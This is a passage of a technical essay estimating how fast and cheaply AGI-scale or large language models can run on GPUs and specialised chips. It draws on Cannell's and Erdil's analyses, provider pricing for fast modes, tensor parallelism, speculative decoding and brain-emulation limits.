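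In 2015 Cannell guessed that a single copy running alone would use 5% of a GPU's capacity. On an H100 it uses a third of 1%, because the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has grown since then.

In practice, costs fall more slowly than the formula predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements by Zhuang and colleagues, who ran medical language models on Nvidia's A800 and found that going from 8 requests at a time to 48 made each token 2.6 times cheaper. If fetching weights were the only expense, each token would have become six times cheaper. The paper's own measurements start from lighter loads, where the cost falls fastest.

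### The memory that copies cannot share

Copies of a transformer can share weights, but each works on its own text and so needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache takes up memory, and the chip must read it on every pass even though only one copy uses it.

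For short texts the cache is small enough to ignore. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes per token by Erdil's figures, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 36 gigabytes, while the weights take about 244. Once seven copies have contexts that long, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Adding more copies then no longer makes each token much cheaper, because every new copy adds another 36 gigabytes to read. Erdil calculates that reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens on H100s, however large the batch.

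Model designers can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, stores a compressed version of about 60 kilobytes per token, or 6 gigabytes for the same 100,000 tokens. The chip then has to do more arithmetic for each token, but this is a good trade because it has so much unused arithmetic capacity.

A brain-like AGI might need to store far more for each copy than a transformer does. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 essay on testing AGI in simulated worlds, Cannell points out that copies with separate experiences can share only their long-term memory. Each needs its own inputs, outputs, current activity, and short- and medium-term memory. If the copies also learn on the job by changing their weights, they gradually lose the shared network that makes them cheap to run.

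### Cannell's thousand GPUs

Cannell's figure of 1,000 GPUs in *Brain Efficiency* comes from the memory that a brain-sized network fills, and his figure of 1,000 copies comes from the arithmetic that those GPUs can do when they run a full batch. An owner who wants only one copy therefore has to buy almost the same machine as an owner who wants a thousand, and most of its arithmetic capacity will go unused. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* puts the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth at about 1,000 to 1 for GPUs of 2022, which could do 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second. Cannell says that ordinary processors had a ratio near 1 to 1 for much of their history. He expects later neuromorphic hardware to return to that ratio, which would let a single mind use all of it.

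Fetching also takes energy. Cannell assumes that a brain-sized network holds 10¹⁵ bits and that each bit travels about 3 centimetres from memory to the GPU. Moving the data for one pass then takes nearly 3,000 joules, so 100 passes per second would draw 300 kilowatts. If a thousand copies shared each fetch, each copy would use 300 watts, which fits his estimate of about a kilowatt or less per copy. The brain avoids this energy use because its synapses store the connection strengths where they are used. It sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

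In the later essay, Cannell was less exact about the number. He expected early AGI to need between 100 and 1,000 high-end GPUs, and a cluster of 1,000 to run between 100 and 1,000 copies "at real-time speed or greater". He still thought a single brain-sized mind was unlikely to be sped up much. He took the size of the network as given and assumed that human speed is the natural speed for a full batch. The bandwidth figures do not support the second assumption.

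### The two cases on a newer chip

The same calculation for more recent hardware assumes an accelerator with 0.19 terabytes of memory, 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one-byte numbers. These round figures are meant to resemble the data-centre GPUs that followed the H100. Case A needs 53 chips to hold its 10 terabytes of weights. Case B would fit on six, but an eight-chip server is a more natural unit and leaves room for the copies' contexts.

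| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 53 | 8 |
| Combined memory | 10.1 terabytes | 1.5 terabytes |
| Combined bandwidth | 424 terabytes per second | 64 terabytes per second |
| Combined arithmetic | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Weights read for a lone copy's pass | 10 terabytes | 0.05 terabytes |
| Highest speed of a lone copy | 42 passes per second | 1,280 tokens per second |
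| Copies at which arithmetic becomes the limit | about 280 | about 5,600 |
| Speed of each copy at that point | 42 passes per second | 64 tokens per second |

A single copy of case A can make at most 42 passes per second, about four times the ten that count as real time, and would use less than half a percent of the machine's arithmetic. At ten passes per second, each copy needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the same 53 chips can run about 1,200 copies. Cannell's conclusion therefore still holds on different hardware. The machine is smaller than his because case A has a tenth of the brain's synapses and each chip has more memory. A network of 10¹⁴ connections at five bits each, or about 60 terabytes, would need 316 of these chips, which could run about 700 copies at ten passes per second.

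Newer chips have hardly changed this result. Case A needs 125 H100s, which can run one copy at about 41 passes per second, or 1,250 copies at ten passes per second each. The results are similar for both generations because memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed have grown by nearly the same factor. Either chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, so any network that fills the memory and uses all of its weights on each pass is limited to about 42 passes per second, whatever its size.

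In these figures, case A can run faster than human speed. The owner can run 1,200 copies at ten passes per second or 280 copies at 42, and both options use all the arithmetic capacity and cost the same per pass. On paper, spreading the weights over more chips also raises the speed, because each chip then has less to read. With 530 chips and about 280 copies in the batch, case A could reach 424 passes per second without costing more per pass. Real machines are slower because the chips have to exchange results many times during a pass, and adding chips does not shorten those delays. The delays limit how fast a whole batch can run, while memory bandwidth explains why running a lone copy is wasteful.

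The conclusion also depends on the assumption that ten passes per second amount to human speed. If a human-like mind needs 100 passes per second, the rate Cannell paired with this network in 2015, a single copy on 53 chips would run at less than half human speed. The owner would need 125 chips to run it at human speed, and each chip would support a tenth as many copies.

Case B is much faster because it is sparse. A lone copy reads only the 5% of weights that it needs for the next token, which alone makes it 20 times as fast as a network that reads all its weights. The rest of the difference comes from the server's eight chips, which provide more bandwidth per terabyte of weights than the 53 chips of case A. Completing more passes per second does not show that case B thinks faster, since one of its tokens may represent more or less thought than one pass of case A.

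Case B loses its advantage as soon as more than one copy runs at once. Different copies need different weights at any moment, so a batch has to fetch more of the network than a single copy does. If each token uses a random 5% of the weights, a batch of b copies must fetch a share of 1 − 0.95ᵇ. This simplifies an expression that Erdil uses for sparse models.

| Copies in the batch | Share of weights fetched | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total | Cost per token compared with a full batch |
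|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,280 | 1,280 | 281 times |
| 10 | 40% | 160 | 1,600 | 226 times |
| 100 | 99% | 64 | 6,400 | 56 times |
| 1,000 | 100% | 64 | 64,000 | 5.6 times |
| 5,600 | 100% | 64 | 360,000 | 1 |

Going from one copy to ten makes each copy eight times slower but lowers the cost per token by only a fifth. Beyond about 100 copies, the batch already fetches nearly all the model's weights, so adding copies reduces the cost without slowing the others. An operator serving case B therefore has good reason to run either a few very fast copies at a very high price or thousands at moderate speed.

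Long contexts make the largest batches hard to reach. Case B's weights leave about 0.5 terabytes free on the eight chips. If its cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, that is enough for 5,600 copies with contexts of only about 1,500 tokens each. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, only about 86 copies would fit. Each would write around 43 tokens per second, because the chips would have to read their whole memory for every pass. A developer with long tasks would need many more chips to run the same number of copies.

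Case A has even less memory to spare. Its 53 chips leave about 60 megabytes for each of the 1,200 copies. If each copy learned different things and had to store its own version of just 1% of the connections, the copies would need another 120 terabytes, or about 630 more chips. The 53 chips can therefore run 1,200 copies only if the copies are nearly identical and have little private memory.

These calculations also assume that the chips reach their rated speeds. Erdil assumes that real systems sustain 75% of an H100's rated bandwidth and 70% of its rated arithmetic speed. With the same reductions, a lone copy of case A drops from 42 passes per second to 32, and the number of copies at ten passes per second falls from 1,200 to about 830. A lone copy of case B drops to 960 tokens per second. The calculations also ignore delays between chips, which would lower the speeds further, and methods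 that produce several tokens per pass, which would raise them.

### Erdil's curve of cost against speed

Erdil's model includes the losses that the simple formula ignores. For a given language model and GPU, it adds up the time spent reading weights and contexts, doing the arithmetic, and communicating between GPUs. It then tries different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and ways of dividing the network among them to find the fastest arrangement at each cost per token. The results form a curve on which faster generation always costs more per token.

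A calculation by Jacob Steinhardt, which Erdil cites, suggests that this curve should be gentle, because using eight times as many GPUs can make a model four times faster while only doubling the cost per token. In Erdil's model, communication between GPUs limits how often an operator can repeat this step, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. Each layer of a standard transformer contains four multiplications that must happen one after another. GPUs sharing the work must combine their results after each one, and even a small exchange can take tens of microseconds. Beyond a certain number of GPUs, the added waiting outweighs the time saved on reading weights.

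Communication between GPUs also affects the cost. In a simplified version of the model, where connections can carry unlimited data, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. Erdil calls this result unrealistic. Real connections have limited capacity, and a larger batch gives the GPUs more data to exchange at every step. An operator who wants high speed has to use a smaller batch than the formula recommends, so each fetch of the weights serves fewer copies.

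The table gives Erdil's results for four models on H100s at $2 per hour. The economical settings are the ones he expects competing providers to choose, and the top speeds are for serving one request at a time, regardless of cost. All the results use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Erdil assumes that the large model accepts each drafted token 80% of the time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so he used a reported one.

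| Model | Economical speed, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Batch size | Top speed, tokens per second | GPUs at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 106 | 460 |

On these figures, unlimited spending would exactly double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B and less than double the speed of three other models. At its top speed, Llama uses 48 GPUs to produce 122 tokens per second for a single user, at about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times the economical price. DeepSeek-V3 at top speed costs about $36 per million tokens, or 33 times its economical price. Its increase is smaller because it is a sparse model, and a copy running alone needs only a small part of its weights.

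The simple bandwidth calculation greatly overestimates the speed of a copy running alone. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights per token. If reading them were the only delay, 14 H100s could produce nearly 1,250 tokens per second for one user. Erdil's model gives 215, about a sixth as many, even with speculative decoding. The ceiling of 1,280 tokens per second for case B is probably too high for the same reason, though a server with faster connections would lose less speed than an H100 system.

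Even the economical settings leave most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights uses about 17% of it when writing tokens at a practical speed, which makes B about 0.17 in Cannell's formula. Estimates that assume a fully busy machine, including the 1,200 copies in case A, could be too high by roughly a factor of six if the machine's owners want reasonable speed as well as low cost.

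Erdil's results also suggest that speed improves slowly as chips get better. Doubling memory bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by around 20% or less when contexts are short, because the delays between GPUs remain. Across three generations of Nvidia GPUs (the V100, A100 and H100), he found that the speed available at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per generation. As a rule of thumb, he also found that the speed of a network that uses all its weights is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a network four times as large runs half as fast.

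Without any adjustment to fit the data, the square-root rule agrees almost exactly with the best speeds Google engineers reported for three sizes of their PaLM model on Google's own chips. But the detailed model assumes groups of eight H100s and standard Nvidia communication software, and Erdil acknowledges that providers may have better software. So for 2026 systems, his dollar figures are less reliable than the shape of the curve.

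### What providers charge for faster service

AI companies now sell the same model at more than one speed, which gives a rough check on the curve. Anthropic says its fast mode "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". According to the company's documentation page *Fast mode*, the service produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second without changing the model's abilities.

| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price multiple | Advertised speed of the fast service |
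|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch of fast mode | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 times standard |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-5.4 | $15 | $30 | 2 | above 50 tokens per second |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $75 | 2.5 | above 50 tokens per second |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the same fast rate. Anthropic states the double price for Opus 5.5 on its pricing page, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives both of that model's rates. The OpenAI figures combine the standard rates in OpenAI's *API Pricing* with the fast rates in its *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a fast price of twice the standard one for the company's more recent flagship.

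At double the price per token and 2.5 times the speed, one copy working non-stop costs five times as much per hour. A customer pays twice as much for a given piece of work and gets it done in 40% of the time. Under Steinhardt's idealized rule, a speed-up of 2.5 times should raise the cost per token by about 60%, so a doubled price is close to what an efficient provider might need. Getting the same speed-up just by running fewer copies at once would cost far more. On the eight chips of case B, cutting the batch from 1,000 copies to ten would raise each copy's speed from 64 to 160 tokens per second, but each token would cost 40 times as much. If the models on sale resemble case B, their providers must be getting the speed in other ways, such as spreading the model over more chips.

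Customers can also pay less by waiting longer. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra through its Batch and Flex services. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, eligible requests to some newer models get 30% off if the customer allows two hours and 40% off for eight hours. Flexible deadlines let a provider fill batches when its chips would otherwise be less busy. OpenAI has also announced a faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses special hardware from the chip maker Cerebras and runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

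Prices are weak evidence of what speed costs to provide. Anthropic charged six times the standard rate for fast service on Opus 4.6 and later only twice the standard rate on Opus 5.5, though it advertised the same gain in speed for both. The change may reflect a different model design, better software, a smaller profit or more spare chips. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart because Anthropic does not publish its batch sizes or the number of chips behind each service.

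The price multiples also reflect more than speed. OpenAI's fast mode comes with more consistent speed at busy times, and its enterprise customers get a guarantee of 99.9% availability. Anthropic doubles the price of both input and output tokens, although the gain in speed is mainly in the output. "Up to 2.5 times" is a maximum, and a customer who gets only twice the speed pays the same price.

Demand affects the price too. To match market speeds and prices, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with about the third power of its speed. A token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would then be worth nearly 16 times as much, so every customer should be happy to pay double for it. But Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for work where a person is waiting. The price of fast mode depends partly on how much those people will pay, so even an accurate price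 list cannot show what it costs to run one copy faster.

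## Finding the fastest that one copy can run

A chip's clock rate is about a million times a neuron's firing rate, but this ratio doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks, because a chip needs many cycles to complete a useful piece of thinking. One pass of a large language model takes from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of cycles.

### Why one pass takes so many cycles

Erdil traced the delays on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU that runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Fetching a number from the nearest fast memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next level takes 200 to 350. Starting each operation in software also takes time. As a result, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds.

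A language model does many of these multiplications in sequence. Erdil assumed about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens per second. In January 2024 he gave this as the reason nobody was serving language models much faster.

Providers have since run models at many times that speed. It was never a limit on one copy, because the 100 microseconds apply to an operator who wants to use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 passes per second if enough chips share the work of reading the weights. Providers also had little reason to go faster. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual target for interactive services as 50 to 100 milliseconds per token,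 or 10 to 20 tokens per second. By the paper's arithmetic, a single A100 could generate about 145 tokens per second for one user with a model of 7 billion two-byte weights.

### Dividing one copy among more chips

Cannell expected extra chips to allow more copies but not faster ones. He is right if the owner divides the network by pipelining, which puts different layers on each chip. A token has to go through the chips in turn, so a single copy runs no faster, but other copies can use the chips that would otherwise be waiting. In tensor parallelism, every chip instead holds a slice of each layer. The chips read their slices at the same time, which shortens the pass, but they have to combine their results before the next step can start.

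Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled how far tensor parallelism can go. The authors work at Nvidia's research division. To the arithmetic and memory times that limit a single chip, their formula adds the delays between chips:

time for one pass = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange)

Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer. Each takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. Their standard chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The table gives the highest speed for a single user with a context of about 4,000 tokens.

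| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips | Gain from 8 to 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 tokens per second | 1,200 | 2,100 | 4.3 times |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 | 9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 | 12.7 times |

Over this range, extra chips make one copy faster, but they also bring the larger Llama close to a ceiling. It has 126 layers, so each token needs 378 exchanges. On 128 chips, the exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds and reading the weights takes about 0.72 milliseconds. More chips could shorten only the reading, so with these delays the model could not exceed about 1,760 tokens per second. The smaller Llama already spends three quarters of each pass on exchanges. The DeepSeek-V3 figures match the time needed to read all 671 billion of its weights. A lone copy needs only about 37 billion of them for each token, so it could probably run faster than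 the table shows.

Exchanges on real machines tend to be slower than 1.5 microseconds. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) derives a budget of 4 to 10 microseconds per exchange for a system that writes a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds. At 10 microseconds, the formula gives the larger Llama about 220 tokens per second on 128 chips, still more than twice its speed on eight. In a workload measured for *flash-comm* (2026), one type of exchange took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds in each step. More chips could therefore make that system much faster, but even if they reduced the rest of the step to zero, those exchanges would limit it to about 600 steps per second.

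An owner can run a copy at close to this speed and still run others. Davies and colleagues found that, at short contexts, slowing Llama 3 70B on 128 chips from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user raises its output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

The same formula applies to the two worked cases, assuming that each network has 100 layers and makes three exchanges per layer. Memory bandwidth limits case A to 42 passes per second on 53 chips. On 128 chips, it reaches about 98, or nearly ten times real time. Davies and colleagues do not split a layer over more than 128 chips because they expect the exchanges to become too slow. If 1,280 chips could exchange results in 10 microseconds, case A would make about 250 passes per second, only 2.6 times as many as on 128 chips.

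Case B gains much less from extra chips because a lone copy has little data to read from memory. It would write about 1,200 tokens per second on eight chips and 2,000 on 128 chips, where exchanges between chips would take up 90% of the time.

Cannell's claim therefore fails for the first factor of ten or so and holds after that. If ten passes per second count as human speed, a developer with 1,000 suitable chips could run case A perhaps 20 times faster than a person. A million such chips would not make it a thousand times faster.

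### Writing several tokens in one pass

A chip that serves one user has idle arithmetic units, which an operator can use to get several tokens from one pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all together against its own predictions for each position. It accepts the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token with its own choice, and discards the rest. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that checking takes almost no extra time because the chip has to fetch the same weights whether it processes one token or five. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output is in theory as good as the large model's own.

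If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, the average yield is:

tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

At the 80% acceptance rate that Erdil assumes, four drafted tokens yield 3.4 tokens per pass, eight yield 4.3, and a draft of unlimited length would yield five. The actual speed-up is smaller because drafting also takes time. It is smaller still on a machine running a full batch of copies, which has no spare arithmetic capacity.

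A text diffusion model works on many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. It starts with a block of blank or random tokens and revises the whole block in each pass until the text is finished. If it completes a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. The model can't fit tokens to others that it settles in the same pass, so using fewer passes tends to lower the quality. Mercury 2, a diffusion model sold by the company Inception, came first among 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), with 1,075 tokens per second in June. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was second with 358.

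Both methods require working on later parts of a text before the earlier parts are final. A brain-like network such as case A continually feeds its own activity back into itself, so it would gain from speculation only if a smaller model could predict that activity.

### Speeds reached in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary GPUs have already passed 1,000 tokens per second with a large model. Independent testers measured eight Blackwell GPUs reaching that speed for one user, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick*. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Better software, including speculative decoding, made the model four times faster than in Nvidia's earlier runs on Blackwell chips. Commercial services also run large models well above Erdil's 50 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests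 AI models, reported more than 400 tokens per second for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active.

Some companies build chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a type of memory that sits beside the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster than the separate memory of a GPU but takes up far more space per byte. Each chip in NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, nearly 20 times that of the GPU in the worked cases. A rack holds 256 of these chips. In independent measurements that NVIDIA published, the system ran Gemma 4 31B, a model that uses all of its 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens.

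At that speed, memory bandwidth no longer matters much. The rack could read all of Gemma's weights in under a microsecond, so nearly all of the 290 microseconds per token must go to other things. Delays between chips are an important part of that time. One hop takes 350 nanoseconds, so 200 hops in a row take 70 microseconds.

Nvidia's engineers shortened these delays by planning every transfer in advance. On most systems, one chip requests data, another confirms that the data is ready, and the transfer may then have to wait for a free connection. In the LPX, software schedules what each chip will send in each clock cycle before the run begins. A chip can also start sending as soon as it has 320 bytes of a result, without waiting for the whole multiplication to finish.

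Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that the testers set the record by sending one request at a time to a private system, whereas the next fastest public service, at 870 tokens per second, was serving many customers. Nvidia also showed a demonstration at 10,996 tokens per second, which nobody outside the company has verified. The 31 billion weights alone need about 62 chips. At the same ratio, case B would need 2,000 chips, or about eight racks, and case A would need 20,000. Nobody has published a test of the system at either size.

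Cerebras, whose hardware runs OpenAI's Ultrafast service, makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. The company claims speeds of 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small model for programming, writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to the article *Cerebras*. Tom's Hardware reports that the wafer is full, so adding memory means removing something else. Cerebras plans to stack more memory on top of the wafer two generations from now.

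The highest speeds come from a chip that can run only one model. Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B permanently into the circuits of its HC1 chip and reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, gives a speed of about 1,900 tokens per second for Cerebras on the same model and notes that nobody had independently tested Taalas's figure.

Taalas also gives a speed of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, a sparse model with 671 billion weights, spread over 30 chips. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* says the company has already reached this speed, but *Taalas HC1* describes the figure as a simulation. If the simulation is right, hardwiring could make even a large model extremely fast.

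| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | company's own test |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | independent test, one user |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Cerebras | 2,100 to 2,500 | company's claim |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 8 Blackwell GPUs | over 1,000 | independent test |
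| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active | commercial service | over 400 | independent test |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 30 Taalas chips | 12,000 | simulation |

Larger models in the table are slower, apart from the simulation, and none comes near case A's 10¹³ weights. Davies and colleagues expected better memory and faster exchanges to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on large models with long contexts. They thought 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts, or new methods that do more of the work in parallel.

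In *LLMs can be faster*, the writer Gwern takes demonstrations like these as a reminder that human thinking speed is not a natural limit for machines. But the first AGI might not have access to the fastest hardware. Taalas can make a chip only after the model is trained. The chip's fixed weights also leave little room for learning on the job, although small sets of additional weights can adjust its behaviour. SRAM chips do not have these problems, because they can load any model that fits.

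### Cannell's argument from energy

Cannell also has a physical argument for slow minds, which does not depend on the design of GPUs. In *Brain Efficiency* he asks why the brain runs so slowly when its voltages would allow it to switch a thousand times faster, in the megahertz range. He thinks the reason is energy:

1. Sending a bit along an ordinary wire uses energy in proportion to the distance. Cannell estimates a practical minimum of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, from the energy needed to keep a signal distinct from random noise. That comes to about 100 femtojoules per millimetre, close to what real chips use.
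2. At this rate, the brain's wiring needs roughly 1 watt for reliable signals at its usual slow pace. The operations at its synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The whole brain uses about 10 watts, so he thinks it is within a factor of about ten of the minimum.
3. Power rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like device that uses 10 watts at a kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz.
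4. A fixed energy budget therefore pays for a fixed flow of information, which is why Cannell thinks a designer must choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one.

Measurements of existing chips support his emphasis on moving data. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. Those values come from an older generation of chips, but data movement still dominates energy use.

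The third step is a weaker argument against fast minds than it may seem. A device that draws a thousand times the brain's power and thinks a thousand times faster uses the same energy for each thought. It would draw 10 kilowatts, about as much as 14 H100s. An animal could never find enough food to run such a brain, but a data centre could power thousands of them. Spread over the surface area that Cannell uses for the brain, 10 kilowatts comes to about a million watts per square metre, which he says is similar to the GPUs of 2021, and engineers already know how to cool those. At a gigahertz, the heat per square metre would be a thousand times greater, and no known system could cool a device that compact.

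Among other objections, critics argue that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving it, so the loss along a wire depends on its design. Cannell's essay makes an exception for light and superconductors, but he considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. His minimum therefore applies to ordinary wires, and is a strong limit only if engineers find no substitute for them.

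A second dispute concerns cooling. Cannell estimated that a brain with a tenth of the radius would reach about 1,180 kelvin, using the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. A critic pointed out that brains and chips lose heat through contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal heatsink. Halving a device's size halves the length of its wires and the heat they produce. Its surface area shrinks to a quarter, but heat escapes through a layer half as thick, so the temperature might not change. The critic was not confident that this would work in practice.

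Cannell replied that he had used radiation only to show how much active cooling a device would need. He also argued that shorter wires do not reduce the energy used at the synapses, so heat per unit of surface would still rise steeply as a brain shrinks. He did not consider the temperature estimate central to his case. The critic also suggested cooling with liquid nitrogen, which could provide a temperature difference about a hundred times larger than the one between brain and blood. This does not save energy overall, because pumping out the heat uses about as much energy as the colder device saves, but a builder with plenty of electricity may not mind.

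The most damaging objection is that Cannell's energy budget applies only to animals. The brain may be as efficient as 10 watts and a skull allow, but AI developers can use more power and more space. Cannell answered that ordinary computers face the same physical minimum energy per operation, and that heat can leave only through a device's surface while the parts that produce it fill the volume. He also agreed that digital minds can think much faster than people, but he thinks that to do so they will have to reach their answers in very few steps, as the brain does. That requirement would constrain the design of fast minds, but it sets no useful limit on their speed.

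### A circuit for every connection

The millionfold ratio would apply to a machine built like the brain, with separate hardware for every connection. An engineer who works on AI chips described such a machine in a comment on Erdil's post. An H100 has about 564,000 units that can each multiply two numbers and add the result in one cycle. Giving every weight its own unit in a network the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The units would run at 1.755 billion cycles per second, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 for the brain, so the engineer expected the machine to be one to two million times faster.

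Erdil replied that the speed of light would prevent this. A chip with 10¹⁵ such units, enough to match a high estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times per second, so the chip could not synchronise all its parts more often than that. Each layer of the network also needs the previous layer's output, so a pass cannot finish in a single cycle.

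The engineer answered that the machine would use perhaps 10,000 chips joined by optical fibres, rather than one chip with one clock, with each group of chips handling one layer. His example was a person who reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds, and he assumed that the signal passes through 187 layers of neurons. At ten cycles per layer, the machine would need 1,870 cycles, so it would have to run at about 6.25 billion cycles per second to react a million times faster than the person.

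That is more than three times the speed of an H100. At the H100's actual rate, 1,870 cycles take 1.07 microseconds. The engineer also allowed for only 1 metre of fibre in total, which is too little for so much silicon. With a metre between each layer and the next, the signal takes another 0.63 microseconds. The machine would then react about 180,000 times faster than the person. His figure of a million was optimistic, but physics seems to permit a very large speed-up.

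Cost is the main obstacle. If the silicon cost as much as finished H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, a machine for 175 billion weights would cost about $9 billion. One for case A's 10¹³ weights would cost over $500 billion and run only a single, very fast mind. The engineer expected nobody to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users earn far more from the same silicon and electricity.

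Taalas's HC1 chip suggests that parts of this estimate are too pessimistic. It fits 8 billion weights on a piece of silicon about the size of an H100, where the engineer's design would fit 564,000. According to *Hardwired*, a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the associated multiplication. But the chip does not use every weight in every cycle. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, at 17,000 tokens per second. With one pass per token, that is about 540 layers per millisecond, whereas the engineer assumed the brain computes one. By that crude measure, the chip is several hundred times faster than the brain, although it runs a network thousands of times smaller.

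### Emulating a brain

An AGI could also be an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Signals in computers travel about two million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, and people sometimes use this ratio to estimate how fast an emulation could run. This estimate has the same flaw as the comparison of clock speeds, because a computer must do many calculations to reproduce each step of a neuron's activity.

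The largest simulations run slower than real brains. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divided each neuron into many small sections to follow the voltage along its branches. Each second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds to compute. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the model.

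A less detailed simulation can include far more neurons. Researchers at Fudan University had earlier simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. They treated each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Their simulation ran between 65 and 120 times slower than real time. Neither model fully copied an individual brain's wiring or could do what the original brain does, so a working emulation might need more detail and run more slowly.

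Communication delays would limit an emulation's speed even if its chips could do arithmetic instantly. Suppose the chips must exchange spikes once for every millisecond of simulated time, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. The exchanges for one simulated second then take 10 milliseconds, so the emulation could run at most 100 times faster than the person. If the chips had to exchange spikes every tenth of a millisecond, the limit would be 10 times faster than the person.

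## Comparing machine speed with human speed

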